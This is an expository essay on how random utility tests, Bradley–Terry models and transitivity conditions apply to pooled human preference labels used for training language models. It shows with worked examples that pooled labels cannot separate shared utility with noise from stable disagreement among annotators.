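A test that never rejects might be too weak. To check, Kitamura and Stoye simulated data from three sets of choice probabilities that violate random utility. With 100 observations per budget, the test rejected random utility in 20%, 33% and 93% of the simulations. With 1,000 observations, it rejected in at least 97% for all three sets. The real survey had between 715 and 1,509 observations a year, so the test would probably have detected violations as large as the simulated ones.

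Pooled data sometimes fail random utility tests. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people online and rejected random utility for the pooled data. A later version, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018), describes the design. Participants chose among lotteries, drawn from a set of five, and a default option that paid 12 tokens for certain. The lotteries paid between 20 and 25 tokens on average, but to learn each prize a participant had to work through a string of additions and subtractions. The strings came in three lengths, to vary the effort of considering a lottery. The default needed no arithmetic and was preselected.

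For every menu they saw, participants made a choice at each of the three effort levels. Pooling therefore gives each level the same weight on every menu, and an average of random utility models is itself a random utility model. So the pooled data could fail the random utility test only if the choices from at least one level failed it. When Aguiar and colleagues tested the levels separately, they rejected random utility only at the moderate level. That was also the only level where they found evidence that adding a lottery raised the share of an option already on the menu.

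Data from the hardest condition passed the random utility test, even though people made their worst choices there. The researchers estimate that about 24% of people in this condition may have picked an inferior option because they hadn't considered the whole menu. The figure was 17% in the moderate condition, which failed, and 4% in the easiest, which passed. A random utility test therefore doesn't measure how attentive people are.

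Some kinds of inattention can't make pooled data fail a random utility test. Suppose each person notices a random selection of the lotteries, picks the best one she has noticed, and takes the default if she has noticed none. If the selection doesn't depend on the menu, she behaves like someone who ranks the noticed lotteries first, then the default, then the others. Pooled data from such people passes the test, although many of them may miss the lottery they would have liked best.

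The choices in the hardest and the easiest conditions each fit some random utility model, but Aguiar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that one model fits both. The same people were choosing from the same lotteries, so their tastes should not have changed between conditions, but an analyst who read each model as a description of people's preferences would conclude that they had.

### Inconsistent people with consistent totals

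A pass doesn't show that everybody was consistent, because contradictions in some people's choices can cancel against the choices of others.

Suppose a hundred shoppers each spend $12 a day on apples and bread for two days. On Monday an apple costs $2 and a loaf costs $1, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped. Ninety of the shoppers are bargain hunters, who buy mostly bread on Monday and mostly apples on Tuesday. The other ten are contrarians, who buy mostly whichever is more expensive. They buy five apples and two loaves on Monday, then two apples and five loaves on Tuesday.

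The contrarians contradict themselves. On each day, a contrarian could have bought the other day's basket for $9 and had $3 left to spend on more of the goods. Each choice therefore implies that she prefers that day's basket to the other, and she can't hold both preferences if she likes having more of both goods.

The totals nevertheless pass. On Monday 90 shoppers buy mostly bread, and on Tuesday 90 buy mostly apples. A consistent population could do the same:

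| Type of shopper | Real population | A consistent population with the same totals |
|---|---|---|
| Buys mostly the cheaper good | 90 | 80 |
| Buys mostly bread on both days | 0 | 10 |
| Buys mostly apples on both days | 0 | 10 |
| Buys mostly the dearer good | 10 | 0 |

One contrarian and one bargain hunter together produce the same totals as one bread lover and one apple lover. So the totals pass as long as there are at least as many bargain hunters as contrarians, and up to half of the population can be inconsistent. If more than half of the population are contrarians, the totals always fail.

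These results assume that the researcher observes the whole population. If the researcher samples different people on the two days, the records can pass or fail regardless of whether the shoppers are consistent. Suppose that half the shoppers always buy mostly bread and the other half always buy mostly apples, so everyone is consistent. If the researcher happens to meet only apple lovers on Monday and only bread lovers on Tuesday, the records fail because they look like those of a town full of contrarians. In a town where nearly everyone is a contrarian, the records pass if the sample happens to include only the few bargain hunters.

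Following the same shoppers on both days prevents the false failure but not the false pass, because adding up the choices before running the test discards the record of who chose what. A researcher with these records could instead check each shopper for contradictions directly.

Larger random samples don't solve the problem either. Suppose that four-ninths of shoppers are bargain hunters, one-ninth are contrarians, and the rest are evenly split between bread lovers and apple lovers. With ten random shoppers on each day, the totals pass about 96% of the time. With a hundred, they pass almost every time. The totals for the whole population fit a random utility model, so more data makes a pass more likely. If all four types are equally common, the population is on the boundary of what a random utility model allows. The chance of passing is then 59% with ten shoppers a day and still 51% with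 a thousand.

Annotators' contradictions can cancel in the same way. Suppose ten annotators in a hundred are swayed by a decoy, picking B when offered only A and B but A when C is added. Another thirty like C best and A second, so they pick A from the pair and C from the full menu. The remaining sixty pick A both times. When C is added, A's share falls from 90% to 70% and B's from 10% to zero. Neither share rises, so the pooled choices from these two menus satisfy regularity, and the decoy effect doesn't show in the totals.

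Pooled pairwise comparisons can pass even when every annotator is inconsistent. Suppose half the annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, while the other half make the opposite choice each time. No ranking could explain any annotator's choices. But each pooled share is one-half, so the three shares sum to 1.5, the middle of the permitted range. Geometrically, the two groups sit at the cube's two empty corners, which are outside the permitted region, but their average is the cube's centre, which is inside it.

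The two groups don't have to be the same size. If a fraction f of the annotators cycle in the first direction and the rest cycle in the other, the sum is 3f, so the data pass whenever f is between one-third and two-thirds. When f is two-thirds, each share is also two-thirds, the same as in Condorcet's three groups of consistent annotators, so no pairwise test on those totals could tell the two populations apart.

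If all the inconsistent annotators cycle in the same direction, the number that can go unnoticed depends on everyone else's rankings. The table gives the limit for annotators who choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

| Rankings of the consistent annotators | Largest fraction of cycling annotators that still passes |
|---|---|
| All A, B, C | 0 |
| Half A, B, C and half C, B, A | 1/3 |
| All C, B, A | 1/2 |

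The cycling annotators agree with the ranking A, B, C on two of the three pairs. A unanimous pool with that ranking has a sum of 2, so adding a single cycling annotator pushes it over the limit. A unanimous pool with the ranking C, B, A has a sum of only 1, so it can include far more cycling annotators without exceeding the limit.

A test is most likely to detect inconsistency when many people make the same kind of mistake. Psychologists have found sets of gambles that lead people into systematic cycles, and *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) uses five such sets to test language models. Mistakes that differ from person to person are more likely to cancel out, particularly in a pool whose shares are already close to one-half.

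### What a failure shows

If pooled labels fail the test, sampling error may be the reason, especially when the shares are based on few labels. If forty annotators judge each of three pairs and the shares are moderate, the standard error of the triangle sum is about 0.14, so an observed sum of 2.1 is weak evidence of a real failure.

Another possibility is uneven assignment, which can arise over time as well as between teams like those in Leeds and Lagos. Kitamura and Stoye assume that households in every year come from the same population, though they acknowledge that slow demographic change strictly violates this. A labelling project that replaces its staff or rewrites its guidelines between batches has the same problem if the batches contain different comparisons. If the analyst has grouped responses into categories, the contents of those categories may also differ between comparisons.

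If none of these explanations fits, at least one annotator must have made choices that no random utility model allows. The size of the violation gives the minimum share of annotators who did. Suppose each annotator would always give the same answer about the same pair. A consistent annotator contributes at most 2 to the triangle sum, and one who cycles contributes at most 3. A sum of 2.2, as in Si's examples, therefore requires at least 20% of the annotators to cycle.

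There is no corresponding maximum, because the same sum could come from a pool in which every annotator is inconsistent, for instance if they all find one pair hard to compare and answer it almost at random. In that case the pair would be causing the inconsistency, and replacing a fifth of the annotators would not fix it.

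## Can agreement and disagreement produce the same pooled data?

Yes. Shares that pass a random utility test usually fit many populations. In some of these the annotators share a utility, and in others they disagree about nearly everything. The simplest case is a 50/50 split on every pair. With three answers, each of these populations produces it:

- Every annotator thinks the answers are equally good and tosses a coin for each comparison.
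- Half the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A.
- Each of the six rankings belongs to a sixth of the annotators.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that pairwise labels can't reveal the mix of tastes in a population. In their model, an annotator's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and her labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Their proof uses a population in which half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have the same weights with the signs reversed. The pooled labels then split 50/50 on every pair, however strongly the two camps feel about the features.

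Chidambaram and colleagues also show that choices from three answers can identify the mix if the answers vary enough. This result depends on their assumptions about the form of utility and noise. Without those assumptions, choices from all three answers can still rule out some populations. The camps ABC and CBA would never pick B, while coin-tossers would pick it a third of the time. But a population spread evenly over the six rankings would also pick B a third of the time, and adding more menus would not distinguish it from the coin-tossers.

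To explain the shares, an analyst therefore has to find out which rankings produced them and whether those rankings vary between annotators or within each annotator.

### Which tastes go together

The mix of rankings is hard to determine from pairwise choices alone because opposite rankings cancel. An annotator who ranks the answers A, B, C and one who ranks them C, B, A together give one vote to each side of every pair. So do an annotator who ranks them B, A, C and one who ranks them C, A, B. Replacing the first two annotators with the second two therefore doesn't change any vote share. The two snack populations in the earlier table differ only by sixteen of these swaps.

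Asking people to choose from all three snacks at once would separate those populations, since only one of them includes people who like B best. With three options and data for every menu, only one distribution over rankings can fit. *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) credits this result to Block and Marschak. For example, people who choose B over C but don't choose B from the full menu must rank A first, B second and C third. The share of people with that ranking is B's share against C minus its share from the full menu.

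From four options on, even data for every menu may not be enough. Fishburn gave the standard example in 1998:

| | Half the population | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Population 2 | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

In both populations, everyone ranks A and B above C and D. If a menu contains both A and B, each gets half the choices. If it contains only one of them, everyone picks that one. If it contains only C and D, each gets half. The two populations therefore produce the same choice shares on all eleven menus, although they have no ranking in common.

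Suppose A is a long answer, B a short answer, C a long refusal and D a short refusal. In Population 1, people who like long answers also like long refusals, so a developer could please everyone with one wordy model and one terse model. In Population 2, people who like long answers prefer short refusals, so each of those models would give its users the style of refusal they like less. The pooled data show how many people prefer A to B and how many prefer C to D, but not how many hold both preferences.

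Turansick proves exactly when this ambiguity arises. Given data for every menu, the distribution is unique unless it puts weight on two rankings that meet all of these conditions:

- They have the same set of options at the top.
- They order that set differently.
- They also order the remaining options differently.

The top set and the remainder must each contain at least two options, which is why the problem starts at four.

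The proof treats each ranking as a route that starts from the full set of options and drops the favourite, then the second favourite, and so on until nothing is left. Data for every menu determine how many people take each step, because those numbers are the alternating sums in the Block–Marschak inequalities. In Fishburn's example, everyone reaches the set of C and D, half by just having dropped A and half by just having dropped B. Half then drop C and half drop D. The analyst knows all four numbers but can't tell how many of the people who just dropped A go on to drop C rather than D.

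Turansick shows that choice shares determine which rankings people hold only when they also determine the weights on those rankings. With four or more options, an analyst can never confirm from choice shares that every possible ranking has supporters.

Caradonna and Turansick (2024) show in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* that two populations match on every menu if and only if a series of trades turns one into the other. In each trade, two groups with the same top set swap their orderings of the remaining options, as in Fishburn's example. In an example with six options, two populations of three rankings each have no ranking in common, and turning one into the other takes two trades, by way of a ranking that neither contains.

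Researchers often rule out some rankings in advance so that the data determine a unique weight for each one that remains. Chambers and Turansick (2024), in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice*, prove that such a model can allow at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 rankings of n options, because the data can't determine more free weights than they have independent numbers. The same reasoning gives a limit of n(n − 1)/2 + 1 when the data contain only choices between pairs.

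| Options | Possible rankings | Most a model can allow with every menu | Most a model can allow with pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 11 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 37 |

With nine options, a unique answer is possible only if the analyst excludes more than 99.5% of rankings before looking at the data. Even that doesn't guarantee one, since Fishburn's example uses only four rankings and still has more than one answer.

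The choice of which rankings to exclude can decide the result. One common restriction, single crossing, requires that the rankings can be ordered along a scale so that the preference between any two options changes at most once from one end to the other, in a direction the analyst fixes beforehand. If she assumes that people who prefer long answers also prefer long refusals, only Population 1 qualifies, and if she assumes the reverse, only Population 2 does. Either assumption gives her a unique answer, but she has then assumed how the two preferences are related, which is what she wanted to learn.

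Lotteries are a partial exception. If everyone ranks lotteries by expected utility, sufficiently rich choice data determine the distribution of preferences. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) extends this result to a model in which people are averse to disappointment. These results depend on mathematical structure that answers to a prompt don't have.

Some populations disagree a great deal, yet no other population would produce the same pooled data. Condorcet's example is one, as shown earlier. The circle of ten answers is another if the data cover every menu, because no two groups have the same top set. Even in these cases, the data wouldn't show whether the rankings vary between annotators or within each of them.

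### A perfect Bradley–Terry fit

The Bradley–Terry model would fit annotators' labels if they had a shared utility and the right kind of noise. But it can also perfectly fit labels from a population with no noise and no shared utility.

The model has an equivalent form in which each answer has a positive weight, equal to the exponential of its score, and wins in proportion to that weight. Give A, B and C the weights 4, 2 and 1. Then p(A,B) = 4/6 = 2/3, p(B,C) = 2/3 and p(A,C) = 4/5. These annotators, who never make a mistake or change their minds, produce the same shares:

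| Ranking | Fraction of annotators | Out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8/21 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 4/21 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 8/35 | 24 |
| B, C, A | 2/35 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 2/21 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1/21 | 5 |

Of the 105 annotators, 70 prefer A to B (40 + 20 + 10), 70 prefer B to C (40 + 24 + 6), and 84 prefer A to C (40 + 20 + 24). The fitted scores put A first, B second and C third, but 65 annotators rank them differently.

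The fractions come from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. It chooses the first-place answer with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses second place the same way from the remaining answers. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes that the model's pairwise probabilities are always Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the construction works for any weights and any number of answers.

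We can also describe the same population in terms of noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that adding independent Gumbel noise to each option's score and sorting the totals gives Plackett–Luce rankings. In the usual account of labelling, an annotator draws new noise for every comparison. If each annotator instead draws noise for each option once and keeps it, the noise becomes her personal taste. Each annotator is then perfectly consistent, but the pooled shares are the same as before.

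Choices from the full menu wouldn't reveal the difference. 60 annotators favour A most, 30 favour B and 15 favour C, which is the 4:2:1 split that the shared weights predict.

Other populations fit the pairwise data equally well. A group of only fifteen annotators does so if five rank the answers A, B, C, two rank them A, C, B, five rank them B, A, C and three rank them C, A, B. Their first choices split 7:5:3, so asking them to choose from all three answers at once would distinguish them from the 105. But with four or more answers, Turansick proves that more than one mix of rankings always fits data of this kind, even if the data cover every possible set of answers. The weights give every ranking some support, so there are always two rankings whose holders could swap the lower parts of their rankings without changing the data.

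Economists have found a similar equivalence in consumer demand. *Price Heterogeneity as a Source of Heterogeneous Demand* (2022) considers shoppers who share a utility function but face different prices. If the distribution of prices among shoppers is stable in a certain sense, the model has exactly the same implications for demand as one in which shoppers face the same prices but have different tastes.

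### What anonymous labels leave undetermined

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how much a single pooled share leaves open. In their model, each annotator has a stable type. When she sees a pair, she may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference, perhaps because the answers seem equal or impossible to compare. The interface forces her to choose, so if she has no preference she tosses a fair coin. Three numbers describe the population's response to the pair:

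- **μ** is the average choice, counting A as +1 and B as −1, so p(A,B) = (1 + μ)/2.
- **τ** is persistent disagreement. Each annotator has her own long-run average choice, and τ is the variance of these averages across annotators.
- **α** is the share of occasions on which annotators have no strict preference.

Anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. For a given μ, the values of α and τ that fit are exactly those in the region

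0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If an annotator has no preference on a fraction *a* of occasions, her average choice lies between −(1 − *a*) and 1 − *a*. Averaging these bounds over annotators gives the limit on α. The square of her average choice is at most 1 − *a*, and the mean of these squares is τ + μ², which gives the limit on τ.

Every point in the region is possible. If all annotators are alike, τ is zero. It is largest when a fraction α of annotators never have a preference and each of the others always prefers one particular answer, with enough on each side to produce μ. Mixing these two populations gives every value of τ in between.

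When μ is zero, the region is the triangle in which α + τ is at most 1, and each of its corners gives a 50/50 split. At one corner, α and τ are both zero and every annotator's preference changes from one occasion to the next. At another, τ is 1 and two equal camps hold opposite preferences that never change. At the third, α is 1 and nobody has any preference.

A clearer majority leaves less room, but still a good deal. These populations all give A two-thirds of the choices, so μ is 1/3:

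| Annotators | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A two times in three and B otherwise | 0 | 0 |
| Two-thirds always prefer A and one-third always prefer B | 8/9 | 0 |
| One-third always prefer A and the rest never have a preference | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| Everyone prefers A one time in three and otherwise has no preference | 0 | 2/3 |

When 95% of the pooled choices are for A, α can be at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19. The remaining 5% could still come from occasional slips by all annotators or from one annotator in twenty who firmly prefers the other option. The pooled data determine both numbers only when the choices are unanimous, in which case both are zero.

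Passing a random utility test on many pairs doesn't narrow the range of τ. For any distribution over rankings that fits the data, τ is zero on every pair if annotators draw a new ranking from it for each choice, and as large as possible on every pair if each annotator draws one ranking and keeps it. The pooled shares are the same in both cases, so the test result is too.

Collecting more anonymous labels doesn't help either. Saravanan and colleagues show that if two populations give the same shares, any test for telling them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

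Undecided annotators may not choose as if flipping a fair coin. If they tend to pick the answer on the left, for instance, even μ no longer measures preference alone. A large τ also doesn't necessarily mean that annotators have different values, since some of them may have consistently read the instructions differently.

### Is noise the simpler explanation?

A defender of the shared utility might accept all this and still argue that noise is the simpler explanation. For three answers, a Bradley–Terry model has two free numbers, because only differences between scores matter, while an unrestricted distribution over the six possible rankings has five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry, most philosophers think simpler theories are better, other things being equal.

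The 105 consistent annotators come from the same weights as the noisy ones, so both accounts have two free parameters, and counting parameters doesn't favour noise. The accounts differ only in whether an annotator draws new noise for each choice or keeps one draw for all of them.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two uses of simplicity: leaving out a hypothesis that the explanation doesn't need (a "razor of silence") and declaring the hypothesis false (a "razor of denial"). The first is reasonable for a developer who only wants to predict the pooled choices of similar annotators. If one score per answer predicts them well, she can use the scores without deciding whether annotators differ. But she can't conclude from the good predictions that the annotators agree, because the model with persistent disagreement makes the same predictions.

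*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about one person. Even an observer who knows everything the person would do can't infer her goals from that alone. The same behaviour fits someone who pursues a goal competently and someone who has the opposite goal and gets everything backwards. The two descriptions are about equally complex, so the observer can't choose between them by simplicity and needs an assumption about how people make mistakes. Separating noise from disagreement in pooled labels requires the same kind of assumption, although the theorem doesn't cover groups of annotators.

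Treating disagreement as noise is reasonable when there is independent evidence of a common standard. If annotators are checking sums, a 90/10 split is probably 10% mistakes. Many comparisons of chatbot answers are different. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two preference datasets and found causes such as length, format, personal taste and refusals, on which people may well hold stable views. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that some labels come from annotators with no underlying preference, and that the field has no tools yet for identifying these labels. It is therefore not safe to assume by default that a split reflects either noise or real disagreement.

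For some decisions the difference doesn't matter. If a developer must give everyone the same answer and wants the one that most annotators choose, a 60% share for A is enough. (The answer with the higher average utility is another matter, since anonymous labels can't reveal it, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out.)

The difference does matter when the developer can correct labels or offer different answers to different people. If the 40% of labels for B are mistakes, she should correct for them and give everyone A. If they come from a minority who consistently prefer B, giving everyone A means 40% of people get the answer they like less every time. If most annotators had no preference, she should let them say so or ask a better question.

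Existing methods treat disagreement as either noise or a persistent difference in taste. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a true label for each comparison and a reliability score for each annotator. If the disagreement is persistent, such a method could rate people with minority tastes as unreliable. Chidambaram and colleagues instead sort annotators into types and train a model for each type, but these types could be groups of people who happened to make similar mistakes if the disagreement is noise.

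Saravanan and colleagues simulated the choice between correcting labels, personalizing answers and asking further questions. The situations calling for each response had matching pooled shares and differed only in the source of the disagreement. With 512 anonymous labels per comparison, a rule based on those labels alone did little better than guessing. The rule became reliable only after the researchers added repeated labels from the same annotators and an option to abstain.

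## Can stricter tests detect a shared utility?

Stricter tests can rule out a model with a single fixed score and independent noise, but they can't confirm that annotators share a score. They check conditions that every model of this kind satisfies and that a mixture of rankings violates only in some cases, so annotators whose data pass every test may still disagree.

### From weak transitivity to Bradley–Terry

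*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, orders the main conditions by strictness and matches each with a model of pairwise choice. The first three conditions in the table apply when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one-half. The last column shows what each condition requires of p(A,C) if p(A,B) is 0.6 and p(B,C) is 0.8.

| Condition | Formula | Matching model | p(A,C) in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
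| Weak stochastic transitivity | p(A,C) ≥ 1/2 | The option with the higher score wins the majority, but some pairs can be much harder to compare than others | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | p(A,C) ≥ the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C) | The same, but the difficulty of comparing two options behaves like a distance between them | At least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | p(A,C) ≥ the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C) | An option's share rises with its own score and falls with its rival's | At least 80% |
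| Quadruple condition | If p(A,B) ≥ p(C,D), then p(A,C) ≥ p(B,D) | Shares depend only on the difference between two scores | At least 80% |
| Loop condition | The log-odds around any loop sum to zero | Bradley–Terry | Exactly 6/7, or 86% |

Each condition implies all the ones above it, but not the ones below. The matches ignore some details about ties and unanimous choices, and the quadruple condition is only the simplest of a longer family. Fixed-score models satisfy the first four conditions, because independent, identically distributed noise makes each share depend only on the difference between two scores. The Bradley–Terry model also satisfies the fifth.

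In this example, random utility requires only that p(A,C) be at least 40%, but it isn't simply a weaker condition at the top of the list. Condorcet's three groups pass the random utility test but violate even weak transitivity. Moderate transitivity, however, implies the triangle inequality, so pairwise data on up to five options that satisfy moderate transitivity always pass the random utility test.

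With six options this is no longer true. He and Natenzon give an example that satisfies moderate transitivity and in which several preferences are unanimous. A ranking that agrees with the unanimous preferences can contain at most one of three others. If everyone had a ranking, the shares of people holding those three would add up to at most 100%, but in one version of the example they are 55%, 35% and 35%, which add up to 125%.

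### Log-odds around a loop

Write L(A,B) for the log-odds of preferring A to B, which is log[p(A,B) / p(B,A)]. In the Bradley–Terry model this equals r(A) − r(B), so the scores cancel around any loop:

L(A,B) + L(B,C) + L(C,A) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

The converse also holds if no choice is unanimous. When every loop sums to zero, an analyst can give one answer a score of zero and find the others by adding up log-odds from pair to pair. Every route to an answer gives the same score. Luce stated the condition in 1959 as a rule about products:

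p(A,B) × p(B,C) × p(C,A) = p(B,A) × p(C,B) × p(A,C)

In Condorcet's majority cycle, p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 2/3. The product of these shares is 8/27, and the product in the reverse direction is 1/27. Each pair's log-odds is log 2, so the sum around the loop is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, whereas Bradley–Terry scores would require zero. The shares pass the random utility test, but no set of scores can fit them. With equal numbers of labels for the three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model would give all the answers the same score and predict a 50/50 split for every pair.

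A different noise distribution wouldn't help, because the shares violate weak transitivity. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, some scoring agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Checking cycles of three is enough. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

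Data can also fail the loop condition without a majority cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits pairwise preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part, and notes that preferences with a cyclic part can still be transitive. In the snack totals, for example, the majorities rank A above B and B above C, with A also above C, but the log-odds around the loop are 1.66, 0.32 and −0.45, which sum to 1.53 rather than zero.

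A failure of the loop condition alone may only mean that the noise has a different shape from the one the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Suppose all annotators share one set of scores, A leads B by as much as B leads C, and 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. Bradley–Terry predicts that 94.1% prefer A to C. If the noise is normally distributed, the figure is 95.4%, so an analyst with enough data would reject Bradley–Terry even though the annotators share a utility. To rule out every fixed-score model, she needs a violation of a condition that doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, such as strong transitivity.

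### Why passing proves less than failing

Passing even the loop condition shows only that one score per answer summarises the pool. The 105 annotators described earlier satisfy it exactly, although they make no errors and between them hold all six possible rankings. Since the loop condition implies the other conditions, these annotators pass every test in the table.

If the compared pairs form no closed loop, the data can't fail the stricter tests either. An analyst can always choose scores that match every share, unless a choice is unanimous. In small datasets with loops, sampling error can hide a violation.

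Standard tests of weak transitivity assume that it holds and look for evidence against it. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) points out that finding too little evidence against the condition is not evidence for it. Toyoda's test therefore assumes a violation and requires strong evidence to reject that assumption. Its statistic uses the three options whose observed shares are closest to violating the condition, and measures how much better those shares explain the data than the nearest shares that violate it. At the 5% level, the analyst concludes that weak transitivity holds if the statistic exceeds about 4.23.

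If the snack totals came from 100 independent choices on each pair, the statistic would be 4.88. The nearest violation is a tie between A and C, which 61 choices out of 100 are just enough to reject. If all three majorities were 60%, the test would need 106 choices per pair. The method assumes that every comparison is independent, so it doesn't directly apply when the same hundred people judge all three pairs.

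With the same independent choices, the snack totals would also be strong evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. Their loop sum of 1.53 would have a standard error of about 0.40, so it would be nearly four standard errors from zero. The analyst could then be confident that the majorities form one order, but that Bradley–Terry scores don't explain the sizes of those majorities.

### Failures without disagreement

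People who share a goal can still produce a violation, so a violation doesn't prove that annotators disagree. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Tversky and Russo (1969), who showed prison inmates pairs of rectangles and asked them to pick the larger one. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates chose the largest rectangle 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. They split 50/50 between the two smaller ones. Strong transitivity would require the 67% to be at least 85%. The task had a correct answer, so the pattern came from the difficulty of comparing different shapes, not from different values.

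Correlated noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose A and B have equal scores, and A* is A with a small error corrected. An annotator's mood or knowledge affects her judgment of A and A* in much the same way, so most of the noise cancels when she compares them. If the noise is normal, then

p(A\*,A) = Φ([r(A\*) − r(A)] / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. Suppose A* leads both A and B by one point, and σ is 1 for A* against A but 2 for A* against B. Then A* wins 84% of the time against A and 69% against B. This violates strong transitivity and the loop condition, even though every annotator has the same underlying scores.

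Models with correlated normal noise always satisfy moderate transitivity, as He and Natenzon show. A clear violation of moderate or weak transitivity therefore rules out these models, as well as those with independent noise. A 1992 review of choice experiments, quoted by He and Natenzon, found frequent violations of strong transitivity but only a few violations of the weak and moderate forms.

Even a majority cycle doesn't require disagreement. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on training language models, lists two known causes of intransitive preferences. One is pooling groups with different preferences, and the other is judging different pairs by different features. For example, suppose every annotator judges answers by accuracy, brevity and tone, and prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three:

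| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

Every annotator then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If they all followed this rule perfectly, the triangle sum would be 3 and the data would fail the random utility test. But if each annotator made a mistake on a third of her choices, the pooled shares would be 2/3 around the loop. Condorcet's three groups produce the same pairwise shares, but here all the annotators apply the same rule.

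Cycles are easy to find when language models are compared on several criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared models on six metrics, including accuracy, running time and length of output, in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. One model beat another if it did better on at least two of three chosen metrics. In 51 subjects, at least one of the 20 possible choices of three metrics produced a cycle among three models. This was a lenient test, since one cycle was enough to count a subject, but it involved no human judgments.

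### The probability of a majority cycle

Liu and colleagues prove that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. They assume that each of m annotators ranks all n answers to a prompt without ties, and draws her ranking independently of the others. In the first version of the theorem, all n! rankings are equally likely. If m and n are both at least three, then

probability of at least one majority cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

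where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In the second version, annotators draw their rankings from a Plackett–Luce model, in which some answers can be better than others. The same kind of bound holds if every answer's weight stays between two fixed positive limits, though the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

A calculation with three annotators shows why the probability rises so quickly. Suppose all rankings are equally likely. Three answers form a majority cycle only if the annotators hold Condorcet's three rankings, one each, or the three reverse rankings. These cases make up 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or one in 18. We can divide 300 answers into 100 separate triples whose rankings are independent of each other. The chance that none of the triples forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

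Cycles are much less common with only three answers. Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six rankings at random and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. Real preferences may have more structure than random ones, and the Canadian experiment by McCausland and colleagues found little sign of cycles.

The Plackett–Luce version also shows that a panel's votes can contain a cycle even when the population's do not. In a very large population of this kind, the pairwise shares follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so one set of scores fits them all. The cycles arise because the panel has a fixed size while the number of answers keeps growing. When many answers have weights within the same limits, many pairs are nearly tied, and a small panel will put some of them in the wrong order. If the number of answers stayed fixed and their weights all differed, the cycles would disappear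 as the panel grew.

A single cycle also counts as a failure under the theorem, even if its majorities are narrow and it doesn't include the best answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, while a fourth beats each of them by majorities of 51% to 53%, so a developer who only wanted the most popular answer could ignore the cycle.

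### Cycles and misfit in human votes

The largest tests on human preferences use Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) analysed 1,493,621 votes on 129 models. They randomly divided the votes in half, used one half to construct extra predictors, and checked whether these improved a Bradley–Terry model's fit to the other half. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, the extra predictors would improve the fit only by chance.

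The first set of predictors, ratings from the first half of the votes, did not reject the model. A second set, designed to capture cycles, did (p = 0.001), though trying two sets makes this evidence a little weaker than the p-value suggests. A further test used ratings updated after each vote and rejected the model far more decisively, but it may also have detected changes in the models or voters over time.

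The misfit made almost no difference to predictions. Tang and colleagues compared methods by their average log loss, where lower is better and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. Elo ratings, which give each model a single score, had a loss of 0.6607. Estimating a separate win rate for each pair of models did slightly worse, at 0.6619, despite using up to 8,256 win rates. A dataset this large can therefore reject the Bradley–Terry model even when a single score per model predicts votes about as well as the alternatives.

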